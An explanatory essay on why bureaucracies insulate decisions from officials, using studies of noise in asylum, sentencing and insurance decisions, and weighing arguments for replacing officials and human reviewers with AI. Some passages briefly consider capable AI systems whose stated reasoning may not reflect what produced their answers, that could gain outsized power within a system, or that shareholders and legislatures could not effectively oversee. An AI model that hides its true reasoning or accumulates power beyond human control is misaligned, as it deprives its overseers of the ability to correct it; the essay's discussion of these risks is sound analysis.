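# Machine intelligence, bureaucracy and the question of why humans remain in the loop

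## How bureaucracies protect decisions from the people who make them

A bureaucracy is a public or private organisation that makes decisions through defined offices, written rules, records and a chain of command. Examples include tax authorities, immigration services, banks and insurers. The procedures people find tiresome, such as forms, second signatures and appeals, exist partly so that the outcome of a case does not depend on who handles it. Public bodies are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into this work. If a machine decides as well as an official does, and with fewer quirks, both the official and the protections around the official may be unnecessary, depending on what those protections are for.

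A worker with a back injury who is refused disability benefit in the United States can ask for a hearing before an examiner, who can reverse the refusal. The law and her medical file are the same whichever examiner hears her case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of asylum decisions, cites figures that Robert Dixon published in 1972 on 252 such examiners. Most of them (153) reversed between 36% and 55% of the refusals they heard, but 19 reversed between 66% and 80%, and 26 reversed only between 21% and 30%. The worker's chances might be about one in four with one examiner and nearly three in four with another. Dixon found the gap "striking and disturbing", though his figures do not settle how much of it came from differences in the claims themselves.

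Idiosyncrasy is the part of a decision that comes from the decider rather than the case, such as the influence of mood, taste, favouritism, self-interest or gaps in skill. Insulation is the set of rules, layers, records and appeals that keep idiosyncrasy from affecting the outcome. Discretion is the freedom the decider still has where the rules do not fix the answer.

### The office and its holder

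The standard model of bureaucracy comes from Max Weber, a German sociologist who wrote in the early twentieth century. In his account, an office is separate from the person who holds it. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility, and the authority to decide belongs to the office, so officials lose it when they leave. Officials get their posts through qualifications and live on a salary; they do not own or inherit their posts or keep the fees they collect. They apply general written rules, record what they do in files, and work in a hierarchy in which each level supervises the one below.

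Weber also held that a bureaucracy comes closer to its full form the more it excludes "love, hatred and every purely personal, especially irrational and incalculable, feeling" from official tasks (quoted in Danzig, 2022, *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*). *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) summarises his ideal civil servant as one who carries out a superior's order as though it matched the civil servant's own convictions. In return, the official bears little or no blame for decisions that keep within the rules. Schmitz and Bryson connect this to democracy because elected legislators set the goals, and the public can trust the administration only if officials pursue those goals and not their own. Weber meant this account as an "ideal type", a deliberately exaggerated model to compare real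 organisations against, and did not suppose that any of them matched it.

Jannis Kallinikos, an organisation scholar at the London School of Economics, treats the separation of office and person as the foundation of bureaucracy. Kallinikos's *The Social Foundations of the Bureaucratic Order* describes organisations as built from roles, which people join to fill, never as whole persons. An accountant uses her ability to keep accounts at work and sets aside her religion, her family quarrels and her opinion of the client. Kallinikos contrasts this with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called total organisations, such as prisons, monasteries and army barracks, which impose their order on a member's entire life. A bureaucracy requires only certain conduct within certain hours. Either side can end the arrangement, and managers can redesign a role or move it elsewhere without changing anyone's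 personality.

The separation of role from person also opened jobs to anyone who met the stated requirements, whereas birth had previously decided who got them. Kallinikos concedes that it is a delicate question how far people can detach a role from the rest of themselves. Bureaucracies rest on the assumption that people can do so well enough.

### Sources of idiosyncrasy and the safeguards against them

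People fall short of that assumption in several ways, and the familiar features of bureaucracy seem less arbitrary when each is matched to the failing it guards against.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, whether by different deciders or by one decider at different times. It differs from bias, which is error that points the same way on average, though both add to the total error. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) popularised the term and distinguishes level noise (one judge is harsher than another overall), pattern noise (two judges who are equally harsh on average rank particular cases differently) and occasion noise (the same judge decides differently on another day). The main device against all three is the written rule, or a weaker form of it such as a guideline or checklist, because it leaves less for the decider to fill in. In an interview with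 Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman gives the example of the Apgar score, a short scoring rule for the health of newborns, which he credits with almost entirely removing noise among physicians.

Sentencing in the American federal courts offers a rough test of what rules do, because rules were introduced and later loosened. In 1986 and 1987, shortly before sentencing guidelines took effect, the disparity between judges was about 17% of sentence length, or some five months, according to research that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite. The guidelines required judges to sentence within set ranges, and variation fell. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, reports that the disparity then doubled. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise returned roughly to its old level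 and that the judges were happier. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the variation changed in the expected direction both times.

Rules alone don't prevent favouritism, because an official who wants to help a cousin can usually find a rule that allows it. Offices therefore use impersonal procedures. A clerk or a computer allots the cases, so the official cannot pick the cousin's file. The official writes down reasons, which a stranger can compare with the reasons in other files, and the losing party can appeal to someone with no personal interest in the case. Kallinikos notes that formal roles make conduct easier to check, because an observer who knows what the role requires can see whether citizens received equal treatment. Competitive examinations similarly limit favouritism in hiring.

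Bureaucracies also have to protect decisions from officials' self-interest. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims and not their own the "principal-agent problem". An official on a fixed salary earns the same whether they approve or refuse a request. Audits make misconduct more likely to be discovered, and hierarchy gives superiors the power to punish it. Schmitz and Bryson describe the rewards with Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge's term "public service bargain", in which officials accept limits on their discretion in exchange for secure employment and predictable promotion. Both the threats and the rewards depend on officials caring about losing rank, income or liberty.

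Bureaucracies also protect decisions from officials' limited attention. An honest official on the fortieth file of the day will miss things. A form covers the same questions every time, including any the official would not have thought to ask. Narrow jurisdictions let officials specialise in one type of case, and a second reader catches some of what the first overlooked.

People also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Because the role is separate from the person, its written duties remain, and a trained successor can pick up the file where the last entry stops. If an organisation's procedures were not written down, it would treat applicants differently after every retirement.

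Appeals apply across all these pairings, because an appeal can correct a decision whatever went wrong with it, as long as the person who hears it does not share the fault.

### How much human deciders vary

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had unusually good data for measuring how much decisions still depend on who makes them. An asylum seeker who comes forward voluntarily in the United States first meets an asylum officer, who can grant asylum or refer the case to an immigration court, where a judge hears it afresh. The judge's decision can be appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to the federal courts of appeals. The researchers obtained about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, and further records from both levels of appeal.

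The data are informative because cases are assigned without regard to merit. Clerks in each regional office assign them to officers at random, and the courts distribute them to even out the workload. Over many cases, two officers in the same building should therefore see much the same mix of strong and weak claims. To tighten the comparison, the study covers only countries that produce many successful applicants, and then narrows to single nationalities.

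An officer counted as an outlier only if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the rate for the whole office. This standard is lenient, since officers in an office that granted 26% of claims could grant anywhere from 13% to 39% without being outliers. In the most consistent of the eight regional offices, 2% of officers were outliers, and in the least consistent, 51% were. An office's overall grant rate does not explain the difference. Two offices had nearly equal grant rates, 35% and 38%, but 6% of officers were outliers in the first and 35% in the second. In the least consistent office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%, and one officer decided 273 Chinese cases without granting any. In the immigration court in Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

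These numbers show that officers' decisions varied, but not which officers were right. The authors expected some variation, since the decision rests partly on whether the applicant is telling the truth, and experienced people can differ about that. But grant rates also differed greatly with the judge's gender and earlier career, neither of which has any bearing on whether an applicant faces persecution.

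The asylum offices also had many safeguards against differences between individual officers. Every new officer took a five-week course, every office held four hours of training a week, and a supervisor reviewed every proposed decision. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think these measures could well explain why several offices were highly consistent. But the inconsistent offices had the same measures, at least officially, so the existence of a safeguard is poor evidence that it works.

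Appeals did not reliably repair the damage either. One court of appeals was about twelve times as likely as another to rule for the applicant in similar cases. Schrag wrote a book with a man who lost before an asylum officer and then before the judge with the lowest grant rate in her court. He lost again before a single member of the Board, and finally in the circuit that sent the fewest cases back. He had already survived torture, and after he was forced to return to Africa, he was nearly murdered again.

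Private firms have the same difficulty, sometimes without noticing. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The quotes differed so much that the customer went to a competitor.

Kahneman and colleagues turned this kind of accident into a method, which they call a noise audit. At a large insurance company, they had realistic, routine cases written up and gave the same files to underwriters, the specialists who set premiums. In Kahneman's account, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), 50 underwriters priced policies that covered financial firms against fraud; Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number as 48. The measure of noise is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters,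 divided by the average of the two premiums. If one sets $9,500 and the other $16,700, the difference is $7,200, the average is $13,100, and the result is 55%.

That was also the typical result. The company's executives had expected about 10%. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%. The losses from high and low prices add up across a large business, because an excessive quote loses the customer and a low one loses money on the policy. strategy+business reports that one senior executive put the annual cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

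Every underwriter in the insurance study read the same file, so differences between cases cannot explain any of the variation. However, the study covered only one unnamed company and used hypothetical prices. The asylum study used real decisions with lives at stake, but its cases were alike only on average. Both studies found far more variation than an applicant or a customer would have reason to expect.

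### What the protection costs

Each layer of review that protects a decision from the person making it has a reason, but together the layers make applicants wait longer. Asylum applicants waited several weeks for an interview and about two more for the decision, which a supervisor reviewed during that time. Officers then referred roughly 65% of applicants to a court that started again from the beginning, with two more levels of appeal above it.

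Rigidity has benefits as well as drawbacks. Officials who must follow procedure respond slowly when circumstances or laws change, which is hard on citizens with urgent and unusual problems. But Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Heath, argue that the same slowness keeps services running from day to day, allows plans that outlast an election, and corrects for governments that change direction too sharply.

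Rules work worst in cases their makers did not foresee. Suppose a benefits office accepts only payslips as proof of past earnings, and a claimant's former employer has gone bankrupt and destroyed the payroll. Every official refuses her. A noise audit would find perfect agreement, but the decision would still be wrong. Insulating decisions from the officials who make them secures uniformity more directly than correctness. Danzig attributes much of the public's resentment of bureaucracy to the way forms reduce a person to a few data points, because people resent a judgement that rests on a misperception of them.

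Organisations therefore leave some discretion in place, and with it some noise, but how much to leave is disputed. Federal judges disliked the sentencing guidelines because they thought their own sense of justice was the right way to decide sentences. Kahneman warned Nesterak that people will sabotage rules if they feel the rules have taken the thinking out of their work. After the asylum study appeared, the *Stanford Law Review* asked the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky what should follow from it. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, he cautioned against drastic remedies for inconsistency, even though the disparities were dramatic.

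### Organisations as an answer to limited minds

Bureaucracy is only partly a defence against bad or erratic officials. In the 1940s Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, gave another reason for organisations, one that would hold even if every official were honest and even-tempered. A single person can consider only a few options at once, knows only some of the relevant facts, and foresees only some of the consequences. Simon called this bounded rationality. An organisation gets around it by dividing a large problem into pieces that one person can manage. It gives each person some of the premises of the decision, such as a goal, a rule or another department's figures, and leaves them to work out only the rest.

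In a related claim, Danzig groups bureaucracies with markets and computers as inventions for handling more information than an unaided person could. Applicants to the asylum service, for example, came from well over a hundred countries. No officer could have known the prisons and police of each, so headquarters employed researchers to report on conditions abroad. The reports probably also reduced noise, since officers who read the same report started from the same facts.

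A bureaucratic device often has more than one function, which matters for any argument about removing it. A file, for example, protects an applicant from a forgetful or biased official. It also passes information between people who could not remember it all, and it lets an outsider find out who made a decision and demand an explanation. Using a decision-maker without idiosyncrasies would weaken only the first reason for keeping files.

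Limited minds also explain why rules are incomplete. Schmitz and Bryson cite Simon, along with Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats" (officials who deal with the public face to face), for the argument that nobody can write instructions to cover every case. Someone has to interpret vague statutes and reconcile conflicting instructions, and until recently that had to be a person.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

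Once a machine can produce a decision, the person's role can take several forms. The usual terms for these roles are also common in debates over automated weapons, where the decision may be whether to fire.

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. In a benefits office, software might assess a claim and draft a refusal, but a caseworker must sign the letter before it goes out. The caseworker is a human reviewer, someone who sees a machine's proposed decision and can accept or override it. Danzig describes a military example, in which a machine identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and a person weighs other considerations, such as whether there is a war on, before anyone launches a missile.

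With a human on the loop, the machine's decisions take effect without anyone approving each one, but a person supervises and can intervene. The benefits software sends its own letters, while a supervisor watches the refusal rate, reads a sample of the letters, and can stop the system or reverse a decision.

When humans are out of the loop, the machine decides and acts without anyone supervising its individual decisions or standing ready to step in. The term applies only to individual decisions, so people may still have written the policy beforehand, and a court may still hear a complaint afterwards.

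Human approval of each decision is older than computers. The asylum supervisor had to approve each officer's decision in order to catch the officer's idiosyncrasies. Having a caseworker review a machine's decisions copies the form of that safeguard, whether or not the machine has the failings that offices devised it to catch.

The need for safeguards is therefore separate from the need for people. An agency could automate every benefits decision and still keep the written rules, the files and the right of appeal, with other machines hearing the appeals. It could also keep a caseworker's signature on every letter but drop the second reader and the audit, on the ground that software is consistent. That consistency mainly affects the need for safeguards against noise. It would justify removing the caseworker too only if the caseworker's sole purpose was to make the decision correct.

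## The case that machines make the safeguards and the people unnecessary

A caseworker's signature on every letter costs money, and an agency may wonder what it is paying for if its software already decides better than the caseworker does. Economists, lawyers and technology writers have made arguments that point towards dropping the signature, and many of the surrounding procedures with it. Most of them defend only part of the case. In full, it has four steps:

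1. Bureaucratic safeguards exist because human deciders vary and have aims of their own.
2. A capable machine varies less than people do and has fewer aims of its own.
3. Where such a machine decides, the safeguards therefore lose their purpose.
4. A person who stays in the process, with the power to change its decisions, is then the main remaining source of idiosyncrasy, so the process would work better without that person.

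### What each step assumes

There is good evidence that human decision-makers vary in their decisions. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai start from the well-documented errors and biases of human administrators and advise agencies to ask whether a new tool is likely to outperform the status quo. This test is fair because the machine only has to do better than the officials an agency actually employs.

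The first step also assumes that the safeguards have no other important purpose. Danzig argues that forms help organisations handle more information than one person could, and they would do so even if every official were fair. Supporters of machine deciders can widen the first step to include this purpose, since a machine with more attention and memory would also need fewer forms. But a claimant would want to know who refused her, and why, however good the official's memory was.

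The second step claims both that a machine is consistent and that it pursues the agency's aims, but the first could be true without the second. Software that gives identical files identical answers could still consistently favour something its developers accidentally rewarded in training. It lacks an official's possible motives, such as wanting a promotion, less work or a permit for a relative, but that does not guarantee that it pursues the agency's aims. The step also assumes that the agency has an aim definite enough for a machine to adopt. Critics deny this, arguing that public bodies have conflicting goals.

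The third step goes from claiming that safeguards are needed less to claiming that they are not needed at all. Suppose officials get 10% of benefit decisions wrong, a second reader catches half of those errors, and each error caught saves $1,000. The second reader is worth $50 a case, so the agency should keep her if she costs $20 a case. If a machine gets only 2% wrong and she still catches half, she is worth $10 a case and the agency should let her go. But if each error caught saves $5,000, as it might when a family would otherwise lose its home, she is worth $50 again. A more accurate machine makes a safeguard less valuable, but the agency still has to compare the safeguard's cost with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

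A similar calculation supports the fourth step. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no decisions and a human reviewer overrides it in 5%. Even if the reviewer catches every machine error, the other 3% of decisions were right until the reviewer changed them. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally serious, any reviewer who overrides more than twice as often as the machine errs must do more harm than good. Reviewers would also bring back the differences between deciders. If every asylum officer in a building received drafts from the same software, any lasting gap between their grant rates would come from their overrides.

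People who accept some or all of these steps disagree about what happens to rules. Some imagine machines that follow rules more faithfully than any official could, while others imagine that most rules will be unnecessary because machines can work out what is best in each case.

### Machines as perfect officials

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government in which machines do most of the work. Justin Bullock is a scholar of public administration, Samuel Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Séb Krier works at the AI company DeepMind. In a summary for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Bullock compares liberal democracy to a highwire act, with authoritarian control on one side and an ineffective state on the other. The three want to know whether AI will upset that balance.

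Bullock and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. Earlier work on "artificial discretion", some of it Bullock's own, implied that agencies should let software act alone only on clear, repetitive and fairly simple decisions. AGI would remove the reason for that limit. If machines beat officials on cost, quality and the number of cases they can handle, Bullock and colleagues write, "good governance would essentially demand widespread automation of governance tasks".

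In one of two proposed designs, an agency consists of a single vast system that runs as many copies of itself as the work requires. The copies share information and divide up the tasks. This design follows Herbert Simon's view that organisations are a way of making decisions with limited minds. If the minds are no longer so limited, the agency can do without most of its ranks and official channels.

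In the other design, the offices stay and machines fill them. Bullock and colleagues argue that machines could ease four difficulties that Weber saw for modern bureaucracies. AGI agents would work faster as the volume of tasks grew. Developers could train them to weigh objective factors without emotion. They would treat similar cases alike, whereas human judgments vary from person to person and from day to day. They could also keep up with increasingly complicated law.

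Only the single system removes most of the safeguards. An agency that puts machines into Weber's offices still has defined roles, ranks and records, so the case for that design is a case for replacing the people and keeping the bureaucracy. *What's old is new*, a chapter on AI and bureaucracy, describes a similar outcome with dismay. It concludes that AI "perfects bureaucracy", chiefly by making it less human, and rejects the idea that AI frees society from it.

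Much of the case for either design follows from defining AGI as a system that outperforms most skilled adults, since such a system will do skilled work well. It is less clear that it will be impartial or predictable, since many very able people are neither. Bullock and colleagues say developers could give a machine these qualities, but they report no experiment in which anyone has done so.

Those who make this case also concede substantial drawbacks. Researchers cannot yet reliably trace how a large model reached an answer, and the reasoning a model writes out may not match what produced the answer. Nobody can punish a machine in the way that deters a human offender. If many agencies use the same underlying model, one fault can do harm in all of them, and local supervisors may not be able to keep up. They think the most important concern may be that very few people would control the whole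 system.

Bullock and colleagues therefore stop short of the fourth step and recommend a mixture of machines and people, with civil servants supervising fleets of AI agents. In their example of a policy analyst's job, one agent reviews licensing regulations, another checks case law and another contacts third parties for data. A human administrator then approves or rejects the combined recommendation. They expect that people may also keep work such as in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy.

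Bullock earlier proposed an "ideal bureaucratic structure", modelled on Weber's, to control groups of intelligent agents, whether human or machine. A machine official would need the right training and certification for its post, incentives to act on that training, and a nomination from a higher authority before it gained more influence. The duties belong to the position, so the structure should work whoever or whatever fills it. Bullock was willing to give up some of the machines' ability to adapt to keep them under control.

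That proposal nearly reverses the third step, because it treats intelligent machines as a new reason to have safeguards. It also shares a weakness with human bureaucracies. Robert Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York in the twentieth century, was so good at using the system to his advantage that he gained enormous power within it, and a capable machine might do the same. Bullock also did not treat the departure of people as a goal. *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (Bullock, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists a shrinking range of tasks for human officials and a loss of control by human managers among the challenges AI creates for public bodies.

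### Machines in place of rules

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, argue in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that people fall back on rules when they cannot predict. Some travellers always get to the airport two hours early because they do not know how long traffic and security will take. On most days they wait longer than they need to. Airports have built shops, lounges and restaurants that make the wait pleasant enough that few people think about the uncertainty behind it. A traveller with a good forecast for the day's journey could drop the rule and decide when to leave based on the forecast.

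Many bureaucratic rules arose from the need for evidence. A benefits office that accepts only payslips, for example, uses them as evidence of what a claimant earned. If software could estimate her earnings from bank deposits, tax records and the wages of her former colleagues, the office would not have to refuse her for lack of a payslip.

Bullock and colleagues give a real example from American tax administration. The Internal Revenue Service audits an unusually high share of the people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low incomes. This is partly because the agency has a program that opens and carries out these audits automatically. The program can handle only simple returns, which people on low incomes tend to file. The audits fall especially hard on Black single mothers. A more capable system could ignore minor discrepancies and work through the complicated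 returns of the rich. A more dispassionate official would not have helped, because the unfairness comes from a crude rule that a machine applies with perfect consistency.

Two law professors, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, apply the idea to legislation in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). Lawmakers have traditionally written laws as rules or standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, tells people in advance what to do, but it fits some situations badly. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, can fit any situation, but drivers may not learn what it required until a court decides. Casey and Niblett expect technology to end this trade-off. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would turn it into "microdirectives", specific instructions for one person in one situation, given before that person acts.

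A speed limit shows how this could work, with invented numbers. Suppose the law sets a fixed limit of 55 miles an hour, and its goal is to keep the combined cost of lost time and accidents as low as possible. Let v be the speed, w the value of an hour of a driver's time, and a a measure of how dangerous the road is. The cost of each mile might then be

w/v + av²

where the first part is the cost of time, which falls as drivers speed up, and the second is the expected cost of accidents, which rises. The total is lowest when v³ = w/(2a).

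Suppose an hour is worth $20 and the best speed on a dry road, given its danger, is 70 mph. If ice makes the road eight times as dangerous, the best speed halves to 35. Drivers who keep to 55 in both conditions lose about 2 cents a mile on the dry road by going too slowly, and about 21 cents a mile on ice by going too fast. With microdirectives, a display in the car would show 70 on the dry road and 35 on the ice.

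Microdirectives could also replace laws that are tolerable only because the police do not fully enforce them. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Bullock and colleagues explain that the law forbids this to leave officers free to decide which cases to punish. Tesla's self-driving software also rolled through stop signs, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues think such strictness would seem draconian if the authorities applied it to people, but they hope automated enforcement will push legislators to fix laws that depend on leniency.

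The two visions of machine government lead to different results at that junction. A perfect official would make the driver stop every time because the rule requires it, while a machine working from the lawmakers' goal could tell the driver to roll through when nobody was coming.

Case-by-case decisions may not help the people whom rules serve worst. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a social technology notes that developers train statistical models to perform well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model may also give no sign that a case is unusual. The claimant whose employer destroyed the payroll is one such case. Software might judge her more fairly than the payslip rule does, but its average accuracy would not establish that.

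### Organisations made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, extends the argument from officials to whole companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines a firm whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a person can. He is 25% sure that his account roughly describes how such firms will work, so it is better read as a scenario than as a forecast.

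A company cannot copy a brilliant engineer, but it could make as many copies of an AI with the same skills and judgement as it could afford to run. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel thinks copying would change management even more than other work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so the company relies on about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace them all, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. Since the copies would share one set of aims, Patel expects no principal-agent problem between the company and its workforce.

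Patel's central AI would also send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned, with almost no miscommunication. A human chief executive depends on filtered reports and can know only a fraction of what happens in a large company. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone. A company that could buy that much managerial attention would have less use for summaries, narrow departments and other ways of conserving it.

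*AI & Humans* (2026) agrees that organisations can add AI workers instantly, but finds that the hard part is giving each one work that complements the rest. Patel himself thinks planning inside a firm needs an outside test, which profits and losses provide, because a firm that grows too large can otherwise lose touch with reality. A benefits agency makes no profits or losses, so it would need a different test.

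Patel also makes an exception to his claim about principal-agent problems. It would become harder to get managers to serve shareholders, because the AIs running the firm would know everything about it while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. Audits and disclosure rules exist partly to protect people in the shareholders' position. On Patel's account, then, a firm might need fewer checks among its workers but more on the firm as a whole.

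Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, makes the related point that orders lose some fidelity at each layer of an organisation. If each layer passes on 90% of the original intent that reaches it, 59% (0.9⁵) survives five layers and 81% survives two. The 90% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that nobody lower down corrects an earlier misunderstanding. It also counts every departure from an order as a loss, even when a regional manager improves the result by ignoring an instruction that makes no sense locally. Machines that passed on every order intact would also pass on the foolish and unlawful ones.

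Information also deteriorates on its way up. An article from MIT Sloan traces corporate hierarchies to the limits of human communication, since one person could not manage a thousand others. According to the article, staff in long-established companies aggregate data, summarise it and turn it into slides as it goes up the chain of command, which slows every decision.

Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that firms are using AI agents to coordinate tasks and share information, which middle managers used to do. She cites the consultancy Korn Ferry's finding that about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. We can't tell from that figure how many of the cuts were related to AI, because companies also remove managers simply to save money.

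### Whether the person has to go too

Suppose the first three steps are correct, and a benefits agency has software whose decisions vary little and serve the agency's aims. The agency has dropped the second reader and most of the other checks, but one caseworker still reviews each decision. She may well be the main remaining source of idiosyncrasy, even if little of it remains. If the software reduces the typical gap between two decisions on the same claim from $1,000 to $10, the caseworkers' overrides could account for the whole $10 and still matter very little.

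Some overrides add a fact about the case that the software lacked, rather than reflecting the caseworker's idiosyncrasies. For example, a caseworker may override a refusal because she knows that a local factory burned down with its payroll records inside. An agency could separate the two kinds with a version of the noise audit, by giving several caseworkers the same files and the same extra facts. Any disagreement about whether to override would come from the caseworkers, while agreement would probably reflect something in the case or a prejudice they all share. A reviewer who overrides 1% of decisions and is usually right makes the system more accurate, so the fourth step depends on how reviewers behave.

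Besides corrections, people may contribute judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the word to mean deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and they separate it from prediction, which machines can supply. In the speed limit example, the machine can estimate how dangerous the road is, but it cannot determine from measurements of the road whether an hour of a driver's time is worth $20 or $10. If lawmakers choose $10 instead of $20, the directive for a dry road drops from 70 to about 56. However, they can make that choice once for every driver, so the need for judgement is a good reason to have people set the policy but a poor reason to keep a human in the loop to approve each number on each display.

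Another reason to keep people is accountability for decisions. Schmitz and Bryson treat AI systems as parts of an institution's structure, not as moral agents. They argue that a bureaucracy that uses AI can be democratically legitimate as long as all its human moral agents are answerable to elected officials. If they are right, a machine that is more consistent than a person still cannot take over that person's role of answering for decisions.

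Adding a person because the machine has faults would be just as hasty. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something an algorithm does badly and add a human to make up for it, without considering how the two will work together. The combination can behave differently from either one alone. An agency deciding whether to keep its caseworker would therefore have to measure how well she and the software decide together, rather than rely on their separate error rates.

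An automated organisation may also need people to do a different job. Patel's shareholders would gain little from a clerk who approved the firm's decisions one at a time, because the clerk would understand hardly more of the business than the shareholders did. They would need someone who could examine the AI management as a whole and replace it if necessary. A legislature with a department run by machines would be in much the same position.

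## The case that machine deciders still need bureaucratic rules

A legislature that put machines in charge of a department would still have to settle the department's purpose, which of its parts could make which decisions, and how citizens could find out their position under its rules. Several scholars argue that bureaucracy exists largely to settle such questions, and that a better decider would not eliminate them.

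Raso and Adelmant (2024), in *Bureaucracy*, point to how a bureaucracy distributes the power to make the state's decisions among different tiers of civil servants. Suppose the tax agency's software puts a woman's income at $21,000 and the benefits agency's software puts it at $18,000, because the two agencies count different things as income. Each figure may be correct for its own purpose. Someone must decide beforehand which figure determines whether she gets help with her rent, and making either program more accurate would not settle that question.

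### Goals without a common measure

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a social technology, published in May 2026, responds to Bullock, Hammond, Krier and others who think AGI could take over most administrative work. Many of them assume that leaders set the goals and that bureaucracies go wrong when orders get distorted on the way down. The essay starts instead from Herbert Simon's view that officials at every level must choose between goals as well as carry them out.

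One of Simon's examples, from a textbook he wrote with Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson, is the Work Projects Administration, which gave unemployed Americans jobs on public works during the Great Depression. The agency was supposed to stimulate the wider economy ("pump priming") and give immediate help to the unemployed, but a project could do one well and the other badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency can afford only one of two projects. Clearing parks would employ 1,000 people within a month and lead to $2 million of further private spending. A dam would employ 400 people within a month and lead to $5 million. To rank the projects, a program needs an exchange rate, k, which is the number of immediate jobs worth as much as $1 million of further spending. The parks score 1,000 + 2k and the dam scores 400 + 5k, so the dam ranks higher only if k is above 200. A better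 machine could improve all four estimates, but no amount of data about parks and dams would determine k.

Optimisation means finding the option with the best score, so it needs a score to start with. It can rule out projects that are worse on both counts, but it cannot choose among the rest until someone sets k, the exchange rate between the two goals. The essay quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off". An official could ask a language model to balance the goals and would get an answer, but there is no general way to measure how good the balance is, and so no reliable way to improve it. Choosing k means deciding who gets help now and who has to wait, which is a political act even if it happens deep inside an agency.

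A convenient measure can also replace the goal. Chinese leaders have rewarded or sidelined provincial officials according to measures such as provincial economic growth. Officials learned to manipulate the figures, and their superiors looked for ones that were harder to fake. According to the essay, the same contest would continue if leaders relied on reports by language models, because junior officials could influence the documents the models read.

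Some goals that seem impossible to compare can be compared. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives an example from American courts, where judges must weigh public safety against liberty when they decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Their survey provides an exchange rate between safety and liberty, but the rate depends on whom researchers ask and how, and a government would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

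If nobody makes the choice openly, the people who build the software may make it by default. One aim in allocating organs for transplant is to save as many lives as possible. Another is to take account of what patients deserve, for instance by distinguishing a genetic disease from organ failure that a patient could have avoided. Allocation algorithms have favoured total benefit. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers this a massive shift in medical ethics, and it appears to have happened without much public debate.

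### Coordination without a centre

In the speed limit example, lawmakers could decide once how much an hour of a driver's time was worth and leave the rest to machines. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), the Yale political economist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could settle most public values this way. He imagined an official making policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the official would list everything that mattered, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. The official would then calculate how much each was worth in terms of every other.

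Lindblom thought nobody could do this in the abstract. In a passage Narayanan quotes, he explains that people who prefer one value to another in one decision may not do so in the next, if they would have to give up more of the other value. An agency might give up 200 immediate jobs for $1 million of further spending in May but refuse the same exchange in January, when families cannot heat their homes. Officials discover what they are willing to give up by choosing between actual policies. They therefore compare a few options directly, and the test of a good policy is that they agree on it, even if their reasons differ.

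Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, gives the example of two politicians who want the same tax cut, one for its own sake and the other only as a means to full employment. They can both vote for the cut, but they might never get to the vote if they first had to agree on whether it was an end or a means.

Lindblom called coordination without anyone in charge "mutual adjustment". Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* contrasts it with central coordination, in which information flows into a centre and instructions flow back out. In mutual adjustment, independent bodies exchange information directly, and each changes its plans in response to the others. People walking quickly towards each other on a busy sidewalk, for example, adjust to one another and pass without injury, though nobody directs them. Decentralisation differs from mutual adjustment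 because it still implies a centre that hands out the work.

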